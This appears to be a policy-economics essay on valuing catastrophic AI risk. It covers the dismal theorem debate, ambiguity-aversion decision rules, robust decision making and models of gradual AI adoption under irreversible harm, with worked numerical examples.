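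The economist Antony Millner shows that some ways of combining individual preferences make a catastrophe count as infinitely bad for society even though each person's utility is bounded. He argues that the usual welfare functions in climate economics handle changes in population size badly, and proposes an alternative that gives catastrophes less weight. An analyst who caps each person's utility should therefore check that total welfare is bounded too.

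### How special the conditions are

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argues that the theorem's conditions do not hold in a wide range of cases. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he tests one of those conditions against economic history. He used output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to measure how quickly declines become rarer as their size increases. The tail index was 4.2 for ten-year declines of at least 15%, and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%.

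With a Pareto tail, expected marginal utility, the average value of an extra unit of consumption, becomes infinite once relative risk aversion reaches the tail index. Nordhaus takes an index of 3 and concludes that risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than normal. But that threshold, one more than the index, applies to expected utility. The threshold for expected marginal utility is 3, which leaves a smaller margin than he suggests. With an index of 2.4, the two thresholds are 2.4 and 3.4, both within Pindyck's range of 1.5 to 4 for risk aversion. The estimate of the index for the worst disasters is also very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.75.

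The larger problem with applying these data to AI is that the disasters were national. Each country could still trade with the rest of the world and perhaps receive aid from it, so the data provide little evidence about a global catastrophe.

Nordhaus also uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12ºC. Weitzman responds to such arguments that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage. AI modellers don't have even an equivalent of the temperature limit, because nobody has a comparable record of what very capable systems can do.

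Pindyck concentrates on the utility function. He finds it reasonable that an extra unit of consumption becomes very valuable when people have almost nothing, but not that it becomes infinitely valuable. He therefore lets the value rise only until consumption falls to a chosen level and holds it constant below that. He compares the thin-tailed and heavy-tailed curves for warming described earlier, assuming that a rise of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T). His formulas give these expected values for an extra unit of consumption at η = 2:

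| Consumption at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 of today's | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 1/16 of today's | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 1/100 of today's | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

In the first row, prevention is worth more with the thin tail, because that tail makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. The heavy tail matters more only if the value of another unit of consumption keeps rising well beyond that point. Pindyck therefore argues that a heavy tail alone doesn't determine how much to spend. With either tail, a significant chance of a near-existential loss is reason enough to act if people can do something about it.

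Weitzman could accept the table and still make his case, because the right-hand column ranges from 9 to infinity and no data show where the value should stop rising. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he adds that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a heavy-tailed and a thin-tailed model should still lean towards the heavy-tailed one. He compares this to a householder who gets conflicting advice about fire insurance from two equally credible experts. The householder should lean towards buying it, because going without insurance is the costlier mistake.

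In the three-outcome example, suppose two equally credible advisers agree on all the probabilities, but one expects the rare loss to be 90% and the other 99%. With no floor, their certainty-equivalent losses are 8.7% and 49.9%, which average 29.3%. A policymaker who gives each adviser's view a 50% probability calculates a loss of 35.3%. With the floor at a seventh of consumption, all four losses are 6.2%, so the disagreement has no effect.

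Weitzman (2011) writes that he is much more committed to the basic ideas than to the mathematical form he gave them. This concedes a good deal to his critics, because the infinity comes from that form. Nordhaus and Pindyck largely agree with the remaining idea, that assumptions about unobserved extremes can decide the result.

### From an infinite value to a policy

Nordhaus points out that the theorem does not include policies. It concerns the value of a sure unit of consumption in an uncertain future, while a cost-benefit analysis measures the difference a policy makes. If nobody could deflect the largest asteroids, the size of the damage they would do would be irrelevant to the budget for asteroid defence. Similarly, the risk of an AI catastrophe is no reason to adopt a rule that only makes chatbots' legal advice more accurate.

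Taken literally, the theorem supports preparing for a catastrophe as well as the policy people usually draw from it, which is making one less likely. If an extra unit of consumption after a catastrophe has enormous value, governments have a strong reason to store food and build refuges. Stores would help after a power grid failure, but not after extinction.

Neither Weitzman nor Nordhaus applies the theorem to AI. Weitzman includes "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible disasters, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement", but neither estimates a probability or a loss. Weitzman thought climate change more worrying than the other dangers on his list, though he called this judgment "little more than raw intuition". He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know how often they hit the Earth, and less about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already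 tried countless mutations. AI has no such record of past events and no comparable process that has tested the alternatives, so by his criteria it looks more like climate change than like asteroids.

### Several catastrophes at once

When Nordhaus objected that the theorem would leave people in "a sea of anxiety" about endless possible disasters, Weitzman replied that only about half a dozen were serious and that each might deserve its own analysis. But adding up separate analyses can give the wrong total. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes. People would pay 10% of GDP to avoid any one of them if it were the only threat, but they cannot spend 120% of GDP to avoid all twelve. Pindyck later developed this problem with Ian Martin.

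Judging each prevention programme separately can lead to far too much spending. Suppose each of twelve independent catastrophes has a 1% chance of taking 90% of consumption, η is 2 and there is no floor. Preventing any one of them is worth 8.3% of consumption, so if each programme costs 8% of today's consumption, every one passes its own cost-benefit test. But all twelve together would cost 96%, leaving people with 4% of today's consumption. With no programmes, the risks are as bad as a certain fall to 36% of today's consumption. The best plan is to prevent just one catastrophe, no matter which. If each programme cost 5%, the best number would be eight.

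Extinction risks interact in another way, because people benefit from escaping one only if they survive the others. If there is a 10% chance that something else kills everyone first, preventing extinction from AI is worth 10% less. Jones suggests including other risks through the discount factor, and expects small ones to have little effect on his results.

If an analyst calculates an AI safety budget separately, the result is provisional, because pandemic defence, nuclear security and AI safety all draw on the same income and may overlap in what they prevent. A finance ministry should compare whole sets of programmes, which requires estimating every risk in the same units.

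### Correcting the other tail

Measures against AI risk can also cause extreme losses. Weitzman raises this problem for climate policy, asking how to compare the bad tail of warming with the bad tails of nuclear power and geoengineering. He also asks whether taking precaution too literally would "freeze all progress", and admits that he doesn't know the full answers.

Suppose a rule delays advanced AI and halves the 1% chance of the 90% loss in the three-outcome example. At η = 2, this is worth 4.1% of consumption. But the delay also leaves a 0.4% chance of an equally severe pandemic that AI-designed vaccines would have prevented. An analyst who adds a risk premium to the AI catastrophe but counts the pandemic at its expected loss of 0.36% will put the net benefit at about 3.7%. Applying the risk premium to both gives 0.8%, so a rule that costs 1% of consumption would no longer be worthwhile.

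A model should value extreme benefits and extreme losses with the same utility function, but the two will not always carry equal weight. With Jones's function at η = 2, even unlimited wealth adds no more than a sixth to today's utility, while a loss can take away all of it. With η below 1, the Student-t distribution from the dismal theorem makes expected utility infinitely high instead of infinitely low, because consumption can grow without limit. An analyst could then appear to prove that almost no danger justifies delay. This is another reason to distrust infinite results, whichever policy they support.

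Longer lives weigh more heavily against the risk than extra consumption does. If AI would halve Jones's mortality rate of 1% a year, a ten-year delay would cause about 5% of the population to die earlier than they otherwise would. If we count only deaths, the delay would have to lower the probability of extinction by about five percentage points to compensate.

A simple count of deaths probably overstates the harm from delay. Many of those who died would be old, with fewer years to lose, while extinction would also kill the young and prevent all later generations. The delay might also postpone the medical benefits by less than ten years if regulators exempted narrow medical systems. These are reasons to use a smaller estimate of the harm, but leaving it out of the analysis amounts to setting it to zero.

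### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If utility has no floor, even an extremely unlikely catastrophe can justify almost any expense. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the standard utility function with η above 1, the spending is justified if the chance of impact is 1 in 10 billion, and even if it is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let ever smaller probabilities of ever larger stakes decide everything. A government that reasoned this way would give great power over its budget to anyone who could describe a sufficiently terrible disaster.

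Assigning extinction a finite value avoids this. The official US value of a statistical life puts the loss at about $114,000 trillion, so spending $10 trillion is worthwhile only if it removes a risk of at least 1 in 11,400. Removing a risk of 1 in 10 billion is worth only about $11 million. Also counting a trillion future people at the same value per life would lower the threshold to about 1 in 1.4 million.

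Officials could instead ignore every probability below some cut-off. Weitzman objects that a probability should not be set to exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. A cut-off also makes the result depend on how analysts divide up the risk. If they split a 1% risk into 10,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of 1 in a million, and a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 would remove the whole risk. The result also depends on the time period analysts use, because a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year looks negligible but adds up to about 1% over a century.

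Most published estimates of the overall risk from AI are not tiny in this sense. Even the sceptical forecasters' median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, or about 1 in 800. The effect of any one programme on that risk may be far smaller. For example, on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $10 billion of AI safety spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1 in 65,000. Expert surveys cannot measure a change that small, so the case for such a programme has to rest on evidence about how it would work.

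## Correcting for disputed probabilities

Suppose two advisers agree on everything in the three-outcome example except the probability of the 90% loss. One puts it at 0.1% and the other at 5%. Both give the 10% loss a 5% probability. With relative risk aversion of 2, the certainty-equivalent loss is 1.4% if the first adviser is right and 31.3% if the second is. A planner who gives them equal weight gets 19.0%. Several rules from decision theory give a higher figure because, under them, the disagreement itself is a reason for caution.

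These rules respond to a puzzle about how people bet. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes Daniel Ellsberg's version, with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, while urn B holds black and red balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. They tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A because they dislike ambiguity. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this preference. Someone who prefers A when betting on black must think black has less than a 50% chance in B. If they also prefer A when betting on red, they must think the same of red, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

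### The rules and their formulas

In the formulas below, Eᵢ[u] is the expected utility if adviser i is right, which is −1.015 for the optimist and −1.456 for the pessimist.

**Averaging** gives each adviser a weight wᵢ:

V = Σ wᵢ · Eᵢ[u]

The analyst has to choose the weights. Equal weights give the same result as if everyone agreed on a tail probability of 2.55%, so the disagreement itself has no additional effect.

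**The worst-case rule**, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms about choice, judges each option by its lowest expected utility:

V = minimum over i of Eᵢ[u]

The analyst supplies a set of probabilities but does not weight them. The loss in the example is 31.3%. The main axiom behind the rule is that hedging between two equally attractive bets, by mixing them, is at least as good as taking either one. For example, someone who tosses a coin to choose which colour to bet on has a 50% chance of winning from urn B, whatever it contains.

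**Smooth ambiguity aversion** lies between the two. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, apply a second curved function, φ, to the expected utilities before averaging them:

V = Σ wᵢ · φ(Eᵢ[u]), for example with φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α

The analyst supplies the weights and α, which measures the dislike of ambiguity. The last column below shows the weight on the pessimist that would give the same loss under plain averaging.

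| Ambiguity aversion, α | Certainty-equivalent loss | Equivalent weight on the pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (averaging) | 19.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 20.6% | 55% |
| 5 | 25.3% | 73% |
| 10 | 27.9% | 85% |
| 50 | 30.6% | 97% |
| Infinite (worst case) | 31.3% | 100% |

Because α multiplies utility, its meaning depends on how the modeller has scaled the utility function. An α of 5 from a study of investors would mean something different here.

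**Robust control** comes from engineering, where designers want a controller to keep working even if their model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, bring the idea into decision theory. The analyst starts from one reference model p, considers every alternative q, and adds a penalty for distance from p:

V = minimum over q of { E_q[u] + ξ · Σ q ln(q/p) }

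which simplifies to

V = −ξ · ln E_p[e^(−u/ξ)].

The analyst supplies the reference model and ξ. A small ξ penalises distant alternatives less, so it represents more distrust of the reference model. The results below use the original example, in which the tail probability is 1%, as the reference.

| Penalty, ξ | Tail probability in the worst model | Certainty-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | 1% | 8.7% |
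| 10 | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 48% | 56.1% |

The losses are lower than under the worst model alone because the penalty offsets part of the fall in utility. The 48% follows from the formula, so no adviser has to propose it. The rule also makes the problem of unbounded utility worse. If the rare loss is 99% instead of 90% and ξ is 10, the certainty-equivalent loss is 98.1%, compared with 49.9% under full trust. With Jones's floor at a seventh of today's consumption, the certainty-equivalent loss is only 8.0%.

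Hansen and Sargent distinguish distrust of a model from doubt about how much weight to give each of several models. For doubt about the weights, the same penalty gives exactly the exponential form of smooth ambiguity aversion, with α = 1/ξ.

**Minimax regret**, which Gilboa and Schmeidler attribute to the statistician Leonard Savage, compares options with one another. The regret from an option is the amount by which it falls short of the best option available, given who turns out to be right. The planner picks the option with the smallest maximum regret:

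minimise over a the maximum over i of { bestᵢ − Vᵢ(a) }

The analyst supplies the set of probabilities and a complete list of options. Suppose a government can do nothing, adopt a rule that costs 5% of consumption and halves the probability of each loss, or impose a ban that costs 16% and removes both losses. In the table, losses include these costs, and regret is in percentage points of consumption.

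| Option | Loss if the optimist is right | Loss if the pessimist is right | Loss with equal weights | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4% | 31.3% | 19.0% | 15.3 |
| Halving rule | 5.7% | 22.6% | 15.0% | 6.6 |
| Ban | 16.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 14.6 |

Averaging and minimax regret both favour the halving rule, while the worst-case rule favours the ban. Smooth aversion switches from the halving rule to the ban when α passes about 2.1.

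A weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. If the halving rule costs 10% and a ban is impossible, the largest regret is 9.2 points for the rule and 4.6 for doing nothing, so the planner does nothing. If a ban becomes possible, the largest regret is 10.7 points for the rule, 15.3 for doing nothing and 14.6 for the ban, so the planner adopts the rule. A lobbyist could therefore win support for a moderate rule by also proposing an extreme one.

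### Who decides how wide the set is

The worst-case rule's result depends only on the most pessimistic probability in the set. In the example, the result changes a great deal if the pessimist's estimate rises, but not at all if the optimist's falls from 0.1% to one in a million.

| Highest tail probability in the set | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% |
| 2% | 15.7% |
| 5% | 31.3% |
| 10% | 47.5% |
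| 20% | 64.4% |

Suppose ten advisers put the probability at 0.1% and an eleventh puts it at 20%. Averaging their estimates gives a loss of 15.1%, while the worst-case rule ignores the ten lower estimates and gives 64.4%. This range is realistic for AI, because the sceptical and worried forecasters mentioned earlier were about as far apart.

The worst-case rule doesn't require the analyst to choose weights, but somebody still has to decide which probabilities are credible enough to include. Klibanoff and colleagues add that a wide set of probabilities can mean either that the evidence is poor or that the planner is very cautious, and an outsider cannot tell which. They argue that their formula separates the two, with beliefs represented by the weights and caution by φ. Larry Epstein disputed this with a series of thought experiments. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a published reply, says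 the model handles them without difficulty.

Hansen and Sargent suggest varying the penalty. An analyst can run the model with many values of ξ and publish the worst-case probabilities each implies, so that readers can see where these stop being believable. In the robust-control table, for example, a policymaker might accept a ξ of 5, which implies a tail probability of 5.8%, but reject a ξ of 2, which implies 48%. Choosing ξ still requires judgement, but a probability is easier to debate than an abstract coefficient.

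None of the rules covers unforeseen events, so the "worst case" in the calculation is only the worst that someone has thought to include.

### When a regulator might use the worst case

US agencies have no agreed method for such cases. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls them a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the fullest discussion for regulators in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), where he considers "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This version needs no probabilities, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's applies the idea to expected utilities.

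Sunstein starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made sense when the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for regulation and added that the threat must be realistic.

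The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in practice. If avoiding a catastrophe costs almost nothing, nobody needs a special rule to justify it. If it costs a lot, people care about what they give up. Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people lose by avoiding it. A regulator can often roughly estimate both without probabilities. Suppose a new technology could bring annual net benefits of $2 billion at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin would ban it to avoid the possible loss, but Sunstein thinks a regulator could reasonably accept that risk.

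Sunstein rejects two familiar objections to maximin. Economists often say that it implies infinite aversion to risk, but he replies that this assumes the probabilities are known. Others, following Milton Friedman, deny that unknown probabilities exist, since the odds people have in mind can be inferred from their choices. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, though the dogs aren't well informed. He gives more weight to the objection that complete ignorance is rare, since regulators can often say that the chance of a catastrophe is, for example, between 1% and 5%.

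When analysts can put bounds on a rule's costs and benefits, a break-even test may be enough to decide whether to adopt it. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The AI rule from earlier sections, which costs 0.5% of consumption, also passes. People would give up 0.7% of consumption for it if the optimist is right and 15.6% if the pessimist is, so the government can act without waiting for its advisers to agree about the tail.

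Sunstein is cautious about applying maximin to AI. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, but he writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. His earlier article *Maximin* (2020) says the rule is generally not a good idea for regulation, and that a chance of "miracles" may be the mirror image of a worst case. He also points out that a society facing ten or a thousand possible catastrophes could spend everything on eliminating one and have nothing left for very bad outcomes that are 90% likely.

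He still favours precaution more than these doubts suggest. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown and waiting would be imprudent. AI is one of his examples. If people then take too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". By his own tests, the case is strong for safeguards that keep most of AI's benefits and much weaker for a general ban.

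### The worst extinction probability in Jones's models

In his slides on Jones's spending model, Lashkari asks whether the planner should be averse to ambiguity. He suggests choosing the action that does best under the worst extinction probability in a set Π:

maximise over a the minimum over π in Π of { π(a) · u(catastrophe) + (1 − π(a)) · u(no catastrophe) }

He gives no results, but Jones's figures show what would change. In the spending model, a planner who thinks risks of zero and 2% equally likely plans for the average and spends 15.8% of GDP a year. Under Lashkari's rule, the planner would treat the risk as 2% and spend 23.2%. (With costs counted over all ten years, both shares belong to risks ten times as large.)

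The rule matters more in Jones's model of how long to run AI. With log utility, the planner runs AI for 40 years if the hazard is 1% a year but never switches it on if the hazard is 2%, so adding 2% to the set is enough to change the answer from 40 years to zero.

More caution can lead to less prevention. The spending calculation assumed that the planner knew how well safety spending works. In Jones's simulations, the share of the risk that spending can remove ranges from 0% to 100%. If the planner also assumes the worst case in that range, spending removes none of the risk and the best budget is zero. Lashkari's formula can thus support either a larger budget or none at all, depending on which numbers the analyst treats as ambiguous. An analyst who applies the worst case only to the size of the danger is assuming the conclusion that the budget should be larger.

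### Worst cases on the other side

The probabilities of forgone benefits can also be disputed. In the table of three options, the ban was best under the worst-case rule because its loss was 16% whoever was right. If the ban also ruled out the AI-designed vaccines from the last section, leaving a chance of up to 5% that a pandemic cuts consumption by 90%, its worst-case loss would be 42.1%, higher than the 31.3% for doing nothing. If the halving rule left medical AI alone, its worst-case loss would stay at 22.6%, making it the best of the three.

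A defender of precaution could reply that the two dangers are not equally plausible. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic would exclude a far-fetched story about missing vaccines. But it would also exclude far-fetched stories about AI, and deciding which stories are far-fetched reintroduces probabilities. Smooth aversion makes this explicit by giving an implausible story a small weight, whereas a worst-case calculation either counts the story fully or leaves it out.

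### Plans that people would abandon

A planner who uses the worst-case rule can make a plan and then drop it, even though the plan allowed for everything that has happened since. An example about bets from Klibanoff and colleagues shows how.

Suppose an AI system has exactly one of three flaws. The chance that it is flaw A is one third, but nobody knows how the remaining two thirds divide between B and C. The developers have already fixed C and can fix only one of A and B before release. Fixing B would cover both B and C, for a two-thirds chance of safety. If they fix A instead, the chance of safety could be as low as one third, because C might be impossible. Under the worst-case rule, they should therefore plan to fix B.

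Suppose a test will now show whether the flaw is C. If it is, the choice between A and B doesn't matter. If it is not, the probability that the flaw is B could be zero, while the probability that it is A is at least one third, so the rule now leads the developers to fix A. They know before the test that they will abandon their plan in the only case where it matters. Planners who average avoid this problem if they update their weights in the standard way.

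Economists have found partial remedies. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that the worst-case rule is consistent over time if the set of probabilities has a particular structure and the timing of information is fixed. To meet those conditions in this example, the planner would have to act as if the chance of flaw A could be anywhere from one ninth to 100%, although everyone knows that it is one third. Hansen and Sargent also seek consistent choices in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, but they acknowledge a tension between consistency over time and the statistical reasoning behind the models. These problems matter little for a one-off decision about a rule, but a good deal for AI policy that officials expect to revise as test results come in.

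### Should a government dislike ambiguity?

A person may prefer urn A because losing a bet on urn B would feel like a mistake. It is less clear why a government acting for millions of people should share this feeling. Expert disagreement about the probability of a catastrophe does not make it worse for someone who dies in it. The calculation already includes the fall in utility from losing 90% of consumption. In the example, a planner who believes that each adviser is equally likely to be right calculates a loss of 19.0%. Using the worst-case figure of 31.3% instead adds 12.3 percentage points solely because the advisers disagree, and money spent for that reason is not available for dangers whose probabilities are better known.

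Klibanoff and colleagues accept that the case for ambiguity aversion as a standard of good decisions is "debatable". The only point they consider beyond debate is that many people would stand by ambiguity-averse choices after thinking them over. This supports using the model to predict behaviour, and perhaps to advise a government that wants to respect its citizens' attitudes, but it doesn't show that those attitudes are wise.

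*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a stronger defence. It defines a choice as objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. The break-even test above meets this standard. When neither option is better under every probability, the planner still has to choose, and the paper gives axioms under which the worst-case rule completes the ranking. On this view, the planner has no single set of weights, so the complaint about moving from 19.0% to 31.3% assumes the point in dispute.

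That defence is persuasive only if the planner cannot rank the advisers at all. An official who thinks the pessimist is probably wrong already has rough weights, which the worst-case rule would discard. Officials know something about the quality of different forecasts about AI, though much less than they would like. This favours reporting the average first and then the ambiguity correction as a separate figure, with its α or ξ stated, so that a minister can see how much of the total comes from dislike of disagreement.

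### Looking for policies that hold up in many futures

In robust decision making, analysts look for the conditions under which a policy fails before they consider how likely those conditions are. Lempert and Popper developed the method at RAND, a US research organisation, from the early 1990s, while working on climate change and the move of communist economies to markets. They look for near-term actions that perform reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever future comes. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes how analysts use computers to stress-test strategies over many possible futures and then pick out the scenarios that matter for policy.

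In the running example, suppose the government considers a certainty-equivalent loss above 25% intolerable and the halving rule costs 5% of consumption.

| Policy | Tail probability at which the loss reaches 25% |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6% |
| Halving rule, if it works | 5.9% |
| Halving rule, if it has no effect | 2.9% |

The rule helps if it works and the tail probability is between 3.6% and 5.9%. If it has no effect, its cost makes the intolerable outcome somewhat easier to reach. A government could test the rule on a small scale, or add a second safeguard that takes effect if the rule fails. A real study would vary dozens of inputs instead of two, including the speed of AI progress, the size of the benefits and other countries' behaviour.

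The method still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the 25% limit and the range of futures. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds would also give every future equal weight. And if every affordable policy fails in some future, the government needs at least rough probabilities to decide which failures it can risk. The advantage is that people then have to debate only a few thresholds, such as whether a 4% tail probability is credible, rather than a complete damage distribution.

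Lempert has recently applied the approach to climate in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that the wider family of methods could repair broken debates among experts, decision-makers and the public. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 forum post, recommends robust decision making as an alternative to the growing number of probabilistic forecasts and points to existing software for it, though its author had not yet seen computational modelling of this kind for AI. Jones's ten million simulation draws already provide most of what such an analysis needs. The remaining step is to compare a few concrete policies across those draws and identify the conditions under which each fails.

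## Allowing for learning and irreversible harm

The corrections in the last few sections change how a planner values an uncertain loss. A planner who expects to learn more has another reason for caution, even if they are not averse to risk or ambiguity.

Suppose adopting an AI system yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that adoption causes an irreversible loss of 12. Adopting now is worth 2 − 0.1 × 12 = 0.8 on average. If waiting one period reveals whether the system is dangerous, a planner can give up the first period's benefit and adopt only if the system is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average, so it is better than adopting now. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. The expected loss from adopting now is still 1.2, so the analyst should add waiting as a policy without changing the loss figure.

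Now suppose the planner can learn about the danger only by using the technology. A planner who waits knows no more in the second period than in the first, and would not adopt then because one period's benefit of 1 is less than the expected loss of 1.2. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and adopting now is better.

Most real cases lie between these two. If waiting has a chance q of exposing a dangerous system, waiting is worth 1.1q − 0.2, which exceeds the 0.8 from adopting now only when q is above 91%. Irreversibility matters as much as information. If the harm were 6 in each period and people could stop it after the first, adopting now would be worth 1.3, more than waiting even if waiting were certain to expose a dangerous system.

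### Gradual adoption across the economy

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each of many sectors uses either an old technology of quality Q_O, which improves at rate g_O, or a new one of quality Q_N, which improves at a faster rate, g_N. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at rate λ per year, and from then on each sector using the technology causes damage equal to d times its output. A sector can return to the old technology with probability 1 − r and otherwise must keep using the new one.

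The planner starts with a belief p₀ that a disaster is coming. Each year without one lowers this belief:

p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^(−λt))

If the technologies suit all sectors equally well and damages are at least as large as output, a sector should adopt when

Q_N − Q_O > pλr · [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output today. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by the present value of the old output it can no longer produce and the net damage it can no longer stop. Solving for d gives a damage threshold. With R for the ratio Q_N/Q_O,

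d* = 1 + (ρ − g_N) · [(1 − 1/R)/(pλr) − (1/R)/(ρ − g_O)],

and every sector with damages below d* adopts. The threshold rises over time because the belief falls and the new technology pulls ahead.

Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial belief that a disaster is coming at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser misuse as well. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average (λ = 5%). Half of the sectors using the technology then get stuck with it, and damages range from one to five times output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. After 30 years without a disaster, a new technology that grows by 2.6% a year is about 20% better than the old one, and the belief has fallen to 5.3%. The bracket is about 125 − 42 = 83, so the threshold is 1 + 0.014 × 83 = 2.16. The adoption shares below come from the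 same equation.

| Years without disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

### Why faster growth can slow adoption

The more productive technology starts to spread earlier but takes nearly 60 years to reach every sector, compared with just over 40 for the less productive one. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the slower spread. Damages grow with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes future output more important relative to present output, so the output lost to a short delay matters little by comparison.

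A sector that permanently suffers annual damages of three times its output has a net loss of twice its output every year. With a 4% discount rate and 2.6% growth, the present value of that loss is 2/(0.04 − 0.026), or 143 times this year's output. At 3.8% growth it is 2/(0.04 − 0.038), or 1,000 times. As growth approaches the discount rate, the optimal adoption share falls to zero.

The result is fragile because it depends on the small difference between 4% and 3.8%. With a discount rate of 5%, the same equation gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, which reverses the order.

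The result that faster growth should slow adoption depends on damages scaling with productivity. Acemoglu and Lensman show in an appendix that if a disaster causes a fixed amount of damage, faster growth speeds up optimal adoption instead. Scaling is a reasonable assumption for cyberattacks, where a more capable model can do more harm, but less reasonable for a flaw in one sector's software that causes the same outage however productive the software has become.

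### What a tax can and cannot correct

Firms adopt a technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a firm counts only the square root of the ratio of damages to output, so it treats damages of four times output as twice output. By their equation, the slower technology then reaches every sector after about 30 years instead of 43.

A tax on use can correct this. If a firm counts damages of γ times output and society suffers d times, the right tax is

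tax = pλr · (d − γ)/(ρ − g_N) · Q_N.

For a sector with d = 4 and γ = 2, the tax on the slower technology starts at 71% of the sector's output and falls to 30% after 20 years without a disaster. The tax on the faster technology starts at five times output, which amounts to a ban. In money terms, the tax eventually falls to zero only if λ exceeds g_N, that is, only if the planner's optimism grows faster than the potential damage.

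The government would need a separate tax for each sector, and it rarely has the information to set these taxes. A single rate works only if the sectors that cause the most damage to society also bear the most damage themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman give the counterexample of social media, where disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Suppose platforms cause damages of 5 and bear 1, while logistics firms cause 2 and bear 1.5. A uniform tax delays adoption in both sectors, but the platforms still adopt first.

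Restricting AI use by sector can change the order in which sectors adopt it. Under what Acemoglu and Lensman call a "regulatory sandbox", sectors with low social damages choose freely when to adopt, and the others have to wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind improves on no regulation, and find that combining it with a uniform tax generally works better than either alone. Such rules suit harms that occur where a licensed business uses AI, but they do little about a criminal who gets a general-purpose model from a permitted sector and uses it to attack a hospital.

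### When people learn only by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the evidence arrives with time, even if nobody adopts. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm is discovered only through use. His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, with probability p, damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful and the planner adopts it at a fraction x of full scale, the planner discovers the harm with probability x.

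If adoption is reversible, a planner with discount factor β should adopt fully in the first period when

p < (1 + β)b / (d + βb).

(The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff equation implies a plus.) With b = 1, d = 3 and no discounting, the cut-off is 50%. Without learning, it would be b/d, or 33%. At a 40% risk, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but accepts this loss to find out whether to continue.

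If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing moves planners towards partial adoption in the first period. In the same example, a planner who puts the risk at 25% would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn. The chance to learn cuts first-period adoption to 75% of full scale, because the rest can follow if no harm appears. A planner who puts the risk at 35% would not adopt without the chance to learn, but adopts at 46% of full scale with it. The table gives Gans's general results for how learning changes first-period adoption. "Optimistic" means that the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage before any learning.

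| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
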